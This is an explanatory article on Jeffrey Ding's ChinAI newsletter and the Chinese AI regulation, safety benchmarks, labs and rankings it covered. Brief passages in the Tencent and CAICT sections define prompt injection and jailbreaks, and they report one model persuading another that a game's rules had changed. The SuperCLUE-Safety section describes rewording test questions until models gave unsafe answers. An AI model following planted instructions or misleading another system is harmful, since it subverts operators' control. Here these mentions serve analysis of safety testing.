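# Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI Newsletter, 2023 to 2025

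## What ChinAI is and how an issue is made

ChinAI is a weekly English-language newsletter about artificial intelligence in China. Jeffrey Ding, an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, has written it since 2018. Most issues centre on one Chinese text, such as a magazine article, a think tank's report or a blog post, which Ding or a guest translates, summarises and comments on. He reached issue #308 in April 2025 and was still publishing in summer 2026.

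The newsletter grew out of an internship. Ding, a native of Shanghai, moved to Iowa City at three, kept up his Chinese at a weekend school and majored in it at the University of Iowa. He then studied international relations at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, around the newsletter's third anniversary, he recalled that a new centre at Oxford on the governance of AI wanted interns and preferred applicants who knew Chinese. While researching a report for the centre, he came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. Few Western analysts had looked at such texts. Ding translated parts of the book and emailed them to ten or so friends, and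 the emails became ChinAI.

The report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, came out in 2018. Ding was the Oxford centre's lead researcher on China by 2019, when the Future of Life Institute interviewed him about the report in *China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*. He later held fellowships at Stanford and then took the post in Washington.

In *ChinAI Newsletter*, the podcast edition of the issues, Ding describes the founding idea as a bet that on many questions about Chinese AI, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", and that they are already publishing what they know in Chinese. The bet works only while few outsiders read them. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) observed that Chinese outlets translated and analysed any big Western AI story within a day or two, while far less Chinese coverage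 reached Western readers.

One of his examples from that first year is Tencent. Amid Western headlines about Chinese technology giants outspending Silicon Valley on AI, the investment writer Li Guofei interviewed Tencent insiders and published an essay in Chinese about the company's work. Li reported that Tencent's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as private property, and that the engineers working only on algorithms were "pitifully few". Ding concluded that Western observers habitually overrate Chinese AI, partly because they do not see technical detail of this kind. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that once the gap in reading closes, "there's no use for me".

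### From ten articles to one translation

Ding begins an issue by scanning the Chinese outlets he follows, many of which publish on the messaging platform WeChat. Most weeks he picks the text himself, but every two months or so he lets readers choose in an issue called Around the Horn, after an American sports debate show. As he explained in *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, from late summer 2025, he previews ten articles from the past week or so, with a few lines on each, a note on the outlet and a link to the Chinese original. Readers vote by replying to the email or commenting on the post, and the winner becomes the next week's feature translation. Votes from paying subscribers "count a little more".

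Ding ran the sixteenth round of voting as issue #283 in September 2024 and the twenty-first as issue #326, or five rounds in 43 issues. At that pace, readers choose only about one feature translation in eight.

Issues follow a fixed order, and *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, from March 2024, is typical. A short "Context" note introduces the source text, in this case an opinion piece by a professional translator in the Chinese edition of the *Financial Times*, and links to the original. A digest, headed "Key Passages" or "Key Takeaways", follows and mixes summary with long quotations and Ding's remarks. The issue then links to the full translation in a separate Google document, so anyone can check the digest against the whole text, and readers of Chinese can check the translation against the original. The issue closes with "Four to Forward", four recommended links, usually to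 other people's research or journalism.

Subscribers receive the same content whether or not they pay. Ding added the option to pay in 2020 and compares it to donating to *The Guardian* or Wikipedia. Part of the money goes to outside contributors. He told the McKinsey interviewer that he had about 8,500 readers. About a year later, in ChinAI's fourth-anniversary issue of 2022, he announced 10,000 subscribers, of whom a little over 180 (less than 2%) paid. Paid subscriptions hit "a bit of a lull" in early 2024. In *Year 6 of ChinAI (The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership)*, Ding (2024) thanked readers for bringing them back up somewhat.

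Ding has mixed feelings about growing the newsletter. In the 2022 issue he defended "slow news" and topics without mass appeal, and he worried that a newsletter with one dominant voice, often a man's, does harm if it gets too big. He uses guest translators to partly address that concern and to share the work.

### A worked example: issue #308

Readers voted for the article translated in ChinAI's issue of 14 April 2025, *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* They chose an editorial from *Beijing Cultural Review*, a Chinese journal of political and cultural thought, on what the West had misjudged about China's AI ecosystem. Ding wrote that in almost twenty rounds of voting he had "never seen a blowout victory" like this one. Marianne Lu, a technology and security policy fellow at the research organisation RAND who had written her Stanford thesis on US-China competition in AI,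 translated the text and wrote the analysis, which Ding edited lightly.

The editorial's subject was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had startled Western markets that January. DeepSeek's models are open-weight: anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and run the model on their own machines. (The editors, like many writers, call this "open source", a term that strictly also covers the code and data needed to rebuild a model.)

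According to Lu's summary, the editors saw DeepSeek's success as a historic event. They considered its results, achieved with relatively modest resources, strong evidence that innovation does not depend on the amount of capital. They noted that users could run the models cheaply and locally, which helped the models spread quickly into education, healthcare and manufacturing and eased worries about data privacy. In their view, large technology companies now had to rethink their strategy of using intellectual property and money to keep rivals out.

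The editors used this account of DeepSeek to make a political argument. They wrote that American developers and their backers play up rivalry with China to win export controls abroad and deregulation at home, and named the investor Peter Thiel as a representative example. They feared that profit-driven automation would erode work, ethics and social ties, and hoped that "collective action under socialism" could protect institutions and everyday life as AI spread. In the closing paragraph, they discussed OpenAI's lobbying in March 2025 for "democratic AI" against China's "authoritarian AI", and argued that the real division was between AI in the hands of runaway capital and AI compatible with society.

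Ding thought the piece made "some overly crude comparisons" and referred readers to an earlier issue, #292, on how Chinese thinkers misread American technology strategy. He ran the piece because he considered the journal an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals and thought it useful to know their views. The label "liberal" fits poorly with an editorial that expresses faith in socialism. In a later voting round, *Around the Horn (26th episode)* of July 2026, he described the journal more neutrally as a leading platform for contemporary political and cultural thought.

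The claim about rapid adoption looks weakest in light of ChinAI's later coverage. Three months after the editorial, Ding titled *ChinAI Newsletter* #321 "Shallow, Narrow, and Slow — the reality of China's DeepSeek adoption". Issue #308 is therefore much better evidence of what one circle of Chinese intellectuals wanted DeepSeek to mean than of how Chinese hospitals or factories were using the models.

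### Which texts get through

Ding uses many of the same sources year after year. In 2019 he listed Leiphone, xinzhiyuan and jiqizhixin, all Chinese technology news sites, among his main sources, and he also drew on Huxiu, a platform that publishes both users' essays and its own reporting. Leiphone and jiqizhixin were again among the sources in the late-summer round of 2025, when six of the ten candidates came from the technology and start-up press and two from CAICT. Ding also regularly draws on SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks Chinese and foreign language models on its own benchmarks. In issue #301, from February 2025, he translated its test of 18 outside platforms that offered DeepSeek's R1 model.

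Such sources cover companies, products, engineers and money well, but they are a less direct guide to what officials think. When the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its plan for spreading AI through the economy in August 2025, ChinAI offered its voters jiqizhixin's reading of the plan rather than the plan itself. ChinAI does translate government papers in other weeks, but everything it carries has first had to get past China's limits on what people can publish. Ding made a related point in a June 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, saying that academics may be in a more protected position to criticise surveillance.

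Voters' preferences are hard to tell because many reply by email. Issue #308 won by a landslide, which suggests that voters like sweeping arguments about the United States and China, but the few public comments are mixed. One reader of the 2025 round asked for the article on a bug in a DeepSeek model or either of two dry CAICT reports on training data. Other people sometimes translate material from the losing articles. After the round that produced #308, for example, the technology writer Rui Ma translated notes from one of the other candidates, and Ding linked to them.

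Having a single translator limits ChinAI's coverage even more. A report on data storage for AI took up two issues in the spring of 2025. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding covered only the key takeaways and asked for volunteers to translate the rest. In March 2026, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he admitted he had got through half of a 40-page document. He tells readers about these gaps, but someone who relies on ChinAI alone still sees the part of a long report that caught his attention first.

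### Diffusion and "unsexy" AI

That attention follows from Ding's academic theory of why some great powers overtake others after a technological revolution. He presented it to subscribers in issue #259 and again in #278, when his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* came out in 2024. Ding argues that countries pull ahead through diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy, rather than by dominating new industries through invention, which is the usual explanation. Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and combine with other advances.

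Diffusion is slow because people have to reorganize their work to use a new technology. Factory owners first used an electric motor to replace the central steam engine that drove all their shafts and belts. Later they ran groups of machines from separate motors, and finally they gave each machine its own, which meant redesigning the factory's layout. The large productivity gains in the United States came only in the 1920s. A country therefore needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology, as well as a few brilliant inventors. Ding argues that this is why the United States gained more than Germany from advances in chemistry, and why Japan's lead in consumer electronics in the 1980s never made it the leading economy.

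By this theory, China looks weaker in AI than headlines suggest. In the 2023 interview, Ding said that China scored extremely high on measures of invention, such as research spending by its top three companies, but only middling on measures such as how many businesses adopt new information technology. He also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, a low bar meant to measure the supply of average engineers. About 400 universities in the United States met it, compared with about 100 in China. He named as one obstacle that Chinese companies could not draw on open-source techniques, which speed diffusion. DeepSeek's downloadable models removed much of that obstacle within two years.

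Ding's taste for what he calls "unsexy AI" has the same origin. His favourite example is an article about a Chengdu company that uses computer vision to inspect knives on a production line. Leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1%, compared with rates that could be as low as 0.2% or 0.3% for similar goods in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland. The 2024 and 2025 issues reflect this preference. They covered China's state project on machine tools, a survey of software developers and, in the week after #308, people who leave technology giants to teach at junior colleges.

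In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly accepted the history behind Ding's theory but questioned its use for the present. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University objected that Ding offers no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance, and that he leaves out politics, though diffusion creates losers who may resist it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine wanted to know beforehand which institutions work, instead of inferring it from the countries that succeeded.

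Ding expects AI to spread slowly in China, so he is likely to notice articles that report slow spread. A run of such articles in ChinAI is therefore not an independent test of his theory. The newsletter does include contrary views. Ding ran issue #308 although he disagreed with much of it, but it was chosen by a readers' vote.

### Translating *anquan*

A translator's choice of words also affects what readers understand. The translator in the March 2024 issue described an online dispute over a research abstract reporting "limited evidence" of slower speech development in bilingual children. Another user, Google Translate and ChatGPT all interpreted the phrase as meaning that evidence existed, with some limits. In academic English, it means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion.

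The most important ambiguous word in Chinese writing on AI is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, used "security" for most of its translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* and added an explanatory note. Ding now often writes "Safety/Security". In English, "AI safety" tends to suggest accidents or systems that escape human control. A Chinese report on AI *anquan* may cover those risks, hacking and data leaks, or "content security", meaning whether a model produces forbidden or harmful text.

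The meaning of *anquan* can depend on which body is using the word. CAICT tests models and publishes the results. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, is the main regulator of generative AI services and can enforce its rules on companies. Ding pointed out in 2023 that the government worries most about services with "public opinion properties" and "social mobilization capacities", and that it makes companies responsible for keeping politically sensitive material off them. To meet the CAC's idea of *anquan*, a chatbot must therefore, among other things, keep to permitted speech.

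## Translations on regulation, safety tests and ethics

China wrote its first rules for chatbots quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 11 April 2023. Seven agencies led by the CAC issued the final text, the Interim Measures, in July, and it took effect on 15 August. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that earlier Chinese AI regulations had taken longer than three months to go from draft to final text.

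The draft set standards that language models could hardly meet. Providers had to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. If a model produced forbidden content, they had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. They also had to check users' real identities and risked fines of up to 100,000 yuan. In the final text, the regulators asked for "effective measures" to improve the data instead of a guarantee. They dropped the three-month deadline, the identity checks and the fixed fines, and exempted anyone who builds a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chinese experts helped shape these changes, according to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan that ChinAI recommended in March 2026.

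The remaining duties are still heavy. Providers must keep output in line with "core socialist values", use lawfully obtained data, label AI-generated images and video, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal content. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In ChinAI #315, *Abandoned?* (June 2025), Ding pointed readers to an analysis by Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium, who counted 3,739 generative AI tools in that registry.

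A companion technical document, which CSET translated, gives companies a way to measure their compliance. Its appendix lists 31 safety risks. A company draws a sample and calculates the percentage of items that contain none of the 31.

ChinAI gave the Interim Measures little coverage when they took effect. The podcast edition, whose narrated issues begin in August 2023, has no feature translation of the measures from that month. Two of the four August issues covered the Beijing neighbourhood where many of China's large models began, and the other two covered a portrait app and AI in medicine. On 11 September, Ding told readers that the government had approved models from eight labs for public release, then turned to how businesses might use such models.

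Ding returned to legal texts in 2024 with the help of guests. Saad Siddiqui compared successive versions of a draft AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Siddiqui and Ang Shao Heng then did the same for a standard on generative AI security. Other groups had already translated early versions, so these "changelogs" covered the edits, which show where drafters tightened or relaxed requirements.

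### A portrait app and a test of labels

The portrait app was Miaoya Camera, called "Fabulous Duck" in issue #234. Users paid 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and uploaded 21 photos of their face, and the app made a digital double for studio-style portraits. Youku, Alibaba's video platform, launched it on 17 July 2023, four days after the Interim Measures came out. Yicai Global reported in *China's Newest AIGC Hype Is About Youku’s USD1.40 Miaoya Camera* that one user waited an hour and 45 minutes behind almost 400 others.

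Ding drew on the Privacy Guard Team, a group of reporters at the Guangzhou newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* who specialise in data protection, to ask what happens to the facial data after users upload it. The company had already changed its user agreement on 20 July, three days after the launch, to restrict the use of uploaded photos, Yicai Global reported. The Interim Measures took effect almost four weeks later, so the public backlash is a likelier cause of the change than enforcement of the new rules.

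Two English-language articles covered this story before ChinAI did. *A New AI-Driven Photo App Wows China, But Privacy Fears Loom* (Sixth Tone, 2023) reported the worries on 26 July, and *AI portrait app latest social media craze; raises data security concerns* (Cheng, 2023) followed in *China Daily* two days later. Ding's issue came out on 21 August. Its contribution was to introduce English readers to the newspaper's privacy team, which he recommended as a regular source.

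Issue #306, from 31 March 2025, came closer to checking rules directly against practice. The CAC had just published its final measures on labelling AI-generated content, together with a mandatory technical standard. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) dates the release to 14 March and the start of the obligations to 1 September. Companies must attach an explicit label that users can notice and an implicit one in the file's metadata. Platforms must also verify and preserve the labels, according to the summary in *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

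The issue's feature translation was a Chinese test of 23 platforms. The testers checked each platform for certain functions and for certain passages in its terms, marking each item with a tick or a cross. One chart covers eight social platforms, and another covers eight AI services, including DeepSeek, Tencent's Hunyuan and ByteDance's Doubao. Most of these AI services got ticks, but Xingye, an app for chatting with AI characters, got a cross for its service agreement.

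Ding published the results five months before the new obligations began, so they are a baseline under China's older labelling rules and cannot measure compliance with the new ones. A tick shows only that a function exists, not that most AI images on the platform carry a label.

Platforms did more as the deadline approached. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that regulators began a three-month campaign against AI misuse in April. In August, the video platform Douyin told creators to declare their use of AI, and the social platform Xiaohongshu issued a three-step guide to tagging posts. The results were uneven. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a review of the first ten months of enforcement, concludes that each platform's business interests shaped the system as much as the state's orders did. It also describes a thriving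 trade in tools that remove watermarks.

### Tencent on alignment and security

Ding devoted two issues in February 2024, #253 and #254, to a Tencent Research Institute report on the security and ethics of large models. The institute, Tencent's in-house think tank, wrote it with a Tsinghua University school, a Zhejiang University laboratory, and Tencent's own Hunyuan model team and Zhuque security lab, according to the abstract of ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024). Some contributors therefore had inside knowledge of Tencent's systems, but also a commercial reason to present them well.

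On security, the authors highlighted a list of ten critical vulnerabilities from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. Its 2023 list began with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. The list also included poisoned training data and leaks of sensitive information.

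The second issue, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics* (Ding, 2024), covers a report whose ethical theme is value alignment. This means getting a model to act on human intentions and values, including in situations its developers did not foresee. Even a model that no outsider can hijack may have learned the wrong aims from its training, so good security does not guarantee alignment.

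Both topics came up again in early 2026 in issue #343, on CAICT's 2025 report about governing AI *anquan*. The report's four authors had ties to CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance. They cited the same OWASP list and a working paper on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) from CISPA, a German research centre. They also named "value alignment lapses" among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. Ding concluded that Chinese scholars and policymakers are "very plugged into" AI governance abroad.

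Some of the report's other evidence was weak. The report cited a game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek's model persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won. Ding thought the game was ordinary chess and pointed readers to a YouTube video of it. The report also warned that criminals could set up KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for hackers, in under five minutes. Ding added a security analysis that found such tools "technically underwhelming".

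Ding writes in his ChinAI summary of the Zhang interview that China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Public evidence on how Chinese models behave under attack therefore comes largely from benchmarks that companies, laboratories and think tanks choose to run.

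### SuperCLUE-Safety

SuperCLUE published its first safety benchmark in September 2023, a month after the Interim Measures took effect, and Ding covered its categories and results in issue #237. The accompanying paper, *SC-Safety* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), cites the new rules as a reason to make models safer. It calls existing Chinese tests too easy, since most models could get over 95% right.

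To make a harder test, the researchers put each question and a follow-up to a model and scored its answers. They kept items that drew an unsafe answer and reworded the others until they drew one or the researchers gave up on them. The follow-ups matter because a model may handle a sensitive question well at first and then give dangerous details when the user presses further.

The result was a set of 4,912 open-ended questions. (The paper also gives the figure as 4,912 pairs, but it puts 80 to 120 pairs in each of twenty-odd categories, which fits 4,912 individual questions better.) The questions fall into three groups. "Traditional safety" covers crime, injury, privacy and morals. "Responsible AI" covers respect for the law, social harmony and psychological wellbeing. The third group tests resistance to "instruction attacks", such as requests to play a harmful character.

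A separate model graded the answers. A risky answer scored 0, a safe but unhelpful one such as a refusal scored 1, and a safe and informative one scored 2. A low total could therefore come from excessive caution as well as from risky answers.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, seven of them through their developers' online services and six with downloadable weights. These are the scores of six of them, rounded to one decimal place:

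| Model | Total | Traditional safety | Responsible AI | Instruction attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 87.4 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 86.7 |
| Xinghuo 4.0 (iFlytek) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 83.8 | 82.8 | 87.8 | 80.7 |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 81.2 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 79.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat (Meta) | 77.5 | 72.0 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| abab-5.5 (MiniMax) | 71.9 | 71.7 | 79.8 | 63.8 |

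The models differed most on instruction attacks, where almost 23 points separated first from last. Closed models took the top five places overall. Meta's Llama dropped the most on follow-up questions, scoring 11 points lower on the second question than on the first.

Small gaps in the ranking mean little because the automatic grader was often wrong. The team compared its scores for one model's answers with the majority view of three people. The grader's scores matched the majority view 77% of the time, but in 15% of cases the two were two points apart on a three-point scale, meaning one rated an answer fully safe and the other rated it risky.

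Xu and colleagues suggested that Chinese models matched GPT-3.5-turbo because they understood Chinese regulations and ethics better. If so, the benchmark partly measures compliance with Chinese law. Severely illegal or "sensitive" answers scored zero, and the law already required Chinese companies to prevent many of these. The scores are good evidence that some Chinese developers had built working safeguards by late 2023, but weaker evidence about dangers that Chinese regulators do not police.

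### CAICT's tests and Ding's correction

CAICT released the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024, and Ding translated the announcement the same month. *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* (Ding, 2024) describes CAICT's aim as an "authoritative" standard. CAICT ran the tests with China's AI Industry Alliance, which helped bring in companies. The test categories included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are much closer to the English-language idea of AI safety than to censorship.

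A third benchmark, Flames, had come out in November 2023. The Shanghai AI Lab and a language-processing group at Fudan University built it to measure value alignment in Chinese.

In June 2025, Ding checked on all three and reported little follow-through. SuperCLUE had updated its other rankings at least weekly but had posted nothing new about the safety benchmark on its website, and the project's code page had not changed since January 2024. The code page for Flames had not changed since December 2023. Only CAICT published new results every quarter. At the end of 2024, for example, it tested nine multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and seven language models against several kinds of attack. But its scope seemed to have shrunk, since the May 2025 update covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact.

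Ding hedged these findings. He said "abandoned" was probably too harsh a word and noted that developers could run some of the tests privately. He also mentioned a newer benchmark that included jailbreak attempts, which SuperCLUE had built with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Ding repeated the point about CAICT's shrinking scope in issue #343. As far as he had read, the governance report mentioned the benchmark only for its hallucination results, with all 15 models above 10%. In issue #351, in March 2026, he wrote that he had "wrongly determined" that the scope had shrunk. He had missed the detailed tests of coding models described in another CAICT report.

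The correction is somewhat too hard on the original issue. CAICT released the coding results in July 2025, so Ding could not have found them in June. The criticism applies better to issue #343, which came out about half a year after the tests.

The July tests covered 15 coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu. CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. These ratings are notably critical for a think tank under the ministry that promotes the industry.

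CAICT doesn't name the models behind most of its results, which limits their use. Only four models rated below medium, and Alibaba had nine in the test, so at least five of Alibaba's models must have rated medium or high. No similar deduction is possible for DeepSeek or Zhipu. Customers can't use the ratings to decide which model to avoid, nor can outside researchers use them to track whether a particular company is improving. SuperCLUE did name its models, but it stopped regular safety updates within months, so neither benchmark provides a public record of one developer's safety over time.

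*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which adds to the difficulty. A "high-risk" coding model might write programs that are easy to hack, or it might help a criminal write malware, and these problems need different remedies. In another test, CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on "sensitive categories". CAICT labelled this a new kind of "content security risk". That phrase covers forbidden speech of any kind, so the figure doesn't measure how much of R1's reasoning is dangerous.

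Some results also lack the numbers needed to interpret them. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 showed a "200% surge" in harmful output when testers tried to induce it. That is a threefold increase, but a rise from 1% to 3% would be a much smaller problem than a rise from 20% to 60%. More concretely, researchers at Peking University found that some inputs, even random characters, could send R1 into endless reasoning, which could tie up a company's computers.

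CAICT opened registration for a new round of tests in 2026. It planned to test models, AI smartphones and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. The certificates could at last link test results to named companies. But registration is voluntary, so the least safe companies can opt out.

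## Translations on Chinese labs and the use of their models

Outsiders learn little about individual labs from CAICT's anonymous ratings. Ding has turned to long Chinese histories of the field to cover the people behind the models. He published the first part of "A Brief History of Large Models in Wudaokou" on 7 August 2023 (issue #232) and the second a week later (#233). Wudaokou is a student district in northwest Beijing, near Tsinghua University. Ding introduced the district by recalling that he had played beer pong there and citing a *Washington Post* guide that described it as a hangout for "poor students and coders".

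Two institutions are prominent in independent records from the period: Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research lab. *CPM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, December 2020) presented a large language model for Chinese in response to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was hard to apply to Chinese tasks. Its 25 authors, all from Tsinghua's computer science department and BAAI, included the professors Tang Jie, Sun Maosong, Liu Zhiyuan and Huang Minlie.

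Tang led a larger project at BAAI called Wu Dao. His team had more than 100 researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Tsinghua University. BAAI unveiled four Wu Dao models in March 2021. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang recalled helping to found the company Zhipu in 2019 to commercialise Tsinghua's research. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models.

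These groups were therefore building large Chinese models about two years before ChatGPT came out, but English-language readers had few ways to learn this. When Ding and Xiao (2023) reviewed 26 large Chinese models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* in April 2023, they knew of no earlier in-depth analysis in English.

Ding titled issue #232 "The Wudaokou Origins of China's Large Models", after a neighborhood in Beijing. The title fits the early models better than those of the later leaders, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are both based in Hangzhou. Their downloadable models would soon outrank Meta's in Chinese tests.

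That October, Ding translated a history of Chinese speech researchers at Johns Hopkins University and explained why he likes such histories. In *The Long Road to Speech AI (part 2)*, he advised researchers, journalists, companies and policymakers to learn about at least three Chinese people in the field before drawing conclusions about it. He argued that the American and Chinese AI worlds are more intertwined than they look, and the article contains good examples. Guoguo Chen proposed the "Okay Google" wake-up phrase while interning at Google, then co-founded a start-up that Baidu bought. Zhifei Li, another Johns Hopkins graduate, sought money for large language models from several Chinese cities in 2020 and 2021, but got none until October 2022.

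### The gap between having a model and using it

Issue #236, published on 11 September 2023, featured Ding's translation of *Midfield contest between large models* (Zhang, 2023), a Leiphone article about businesses. The article reported that China had released 130 large models by July but that many companies were not really using them. Less than two weeks before the issue came out, eight Chinese labs had won approval to offer their models to the public. Baidu's Ernie Bot had drawn most of the attention. On its first day, people downloaded it an estimated 313,000 times from Apple's app store, compared with 3,832 times for Zhipu's app.

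Zhang's main source was Wang Feng, who ran a content and marketing company. Wang expected AI to write most online content one day, so he moved some of his staff into an AI lab at the start of 2023. They found that general-purpose models gave generic answers. For example, a shopper who asked how to choose tea leaves got a list of things to consider, which did not help much with the decision.

Training a new model from scratch would have cost far too much, so Wang decided to fine-tune an existing one, training it further on his company's specialist knowledge, and to run it on local machines. But he still had to choose a model, and comparing all the candidates would have taken too much labour. Zhang called the general problem a "high wall". The developers had capable models but lacked professional knowledge, while the companies with industry data could not take part in building the models.

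Baidu offered Qianfan, a cloud platform it had launched in March. Customers could choose among 42 models, including Ernie and foreign ones such as Meta's Llama 2, and fine-tune them on their own data or on one of 41 ready-made data sets. The platform also had tools for evaluating and deploying the result. Baidu's cloud unit said that a trial that once took an algorithm team a week now took a day. The unit expected internet companies to use the platform on their own. For customers who knew less about AI, it offered packaged systems for government, finance, manufacturing and transport, along with 11 finished applications.

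The article explains the problem much better than the solution. Zhang warned early on that large models might prove "showy but not practical", then spent most of the piece on Baidu's products and relied on Baidu's figures. For example, Baidu claimed more than 10,000 active companies on Qianfan, but Zhang did not say what made a company "active" or how many paid. Nor did he report that Wang had tried the platform.

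Zhang blamed the gap mainly on government policy, which had not yet opened up. That explanation now looks weak, because the Interim Measures already exempted models that companies did not offer to the public, and approvals soon became common. TechNode (2024) reported that by August 2024 the regulator had approved more than 180 models and counted 564 million registered users. Companies still struggled to use the models well, so Wang's practical complaints explain the gap better.

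Baidu's early lead did not last either. In November 2023 its chief executive, Robin Li, called building AI models an "enormous waste of social resources", *Fortune* reported (Confino, 2023). Li had an obvious interest in discouraging rivals. By February 2025 Baidu still faced competing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others, according to *Fortune* (2025).

### SuperCLUE's capability rankings

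Companies choosing a model could consult rankings such as SuperCLUE's, which Ding had covered since May 2023. Ding writes in *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* that SuperCLUE began as a team of university researchers, many from Westlake University in Hangzhou. By October 2024 it was calling itself an independent evaluator of artificial general intelligence.

The team's first paper, *SuperCLUE* (2023), describes a ranking with three parts. In the first, users talk to two anonymous models at a time and rate them. In the second, models answer open-ended questions, some with follow-ups, and GPT-4 grades the answers. The third uses closed questions with standard answers. The researchers considered users' ratings the most authoritative measure, but these ratings are slow to collect, and the other two parts are easier to repeat with each new model.

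Readers chose SuperCLUE's October 2024 report for issue #291. Ding reported in *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones* that the best Chinese model trailed the best foreign one by 30.12% in May 2023 and by only 1.29% in August 2024. The gap widened to 8% after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On a separate set of hard tasks, o1-preview scored 64.89, compared with 51.09 for the best Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus.

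One of the hard questions concerned a company planning a conference. It wants as many guests as possible for at most 1,000,000 yuan. Food costs *c* yuan per guest, the venue has an area of *A* square metres, and the rent per square metre rises with the number of guests, *p*, as *kp*. The total cost is therefore *kpA* + *cp*, and the budget allows

*p* = 1,000,000 / (*kA* + *c*)

guests, or the venue's capacity if that is smaller. Simple algebra is enough to solve this, but the question demands the method of Lagrange multipliers, a technique from calculus. It therefore tests whether a model follows instructions as well as whether it can reason.

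Chinese open-weight models did better against their direct competitors. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5 beat Meta's best Llama models. The largest Qwen2.5 scored 68.90, only 2.34 points below the average of the world's top five closed models. Among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run, versions of Qwen and GLM ranked above Google's Gemma.

Ding noted that these results were all on Chinese-language tasks, which is an important limit. In an earlier round, Baidu's Ernie rose sharply in the rankings partly because it handled Chinese idioms well. Very small gaps are also hard to trust if a model does the grading, since the automatic grader in SuperCLUE's safety benchmark was often wrong. The 1.29% gap could easily be noise, but the fall from 30% is too large to dismiss as noise.

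In the same issue, Ding named DeepSeek as one of the Chinese companies that had "really impressed lately" and recommended a translated interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. This was in late 2024, before the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, though Ding did not predict that the company would become famous. He had found the interview through Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

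Chinese labs' lead in open-weight models has held up outside Chinese-language tests. The Wire China (2026) reported that by mid-2025, developers were downloading more models from China than from any other country on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace the rise of these models to the scramble among Chinese labs after the release of ChatGPT and the start of American chip controls in late 2022.

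The overall gap with American labs is harder to measure. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (July 2026) placed Zhipu's latest model among the world's top open models, especially for coding and long tasks. The notice is promotional and leaves out closed models. The best American closed models are still some months ahead of any Chinese model.

That gap is small given China's shortage of computing power. The United States has about three quarters of the world's total, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Wire China that he was puzzled by how Chinese labs kept pace with so much less. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes limited access to leading chips as a constraint on training models, running them and testing their safety. But ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American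 models* (2026) cites a Leiphone report that large Chinese technology firms were increasingly buying export-controlled Nvidia chips directly instead of through intermediaries.

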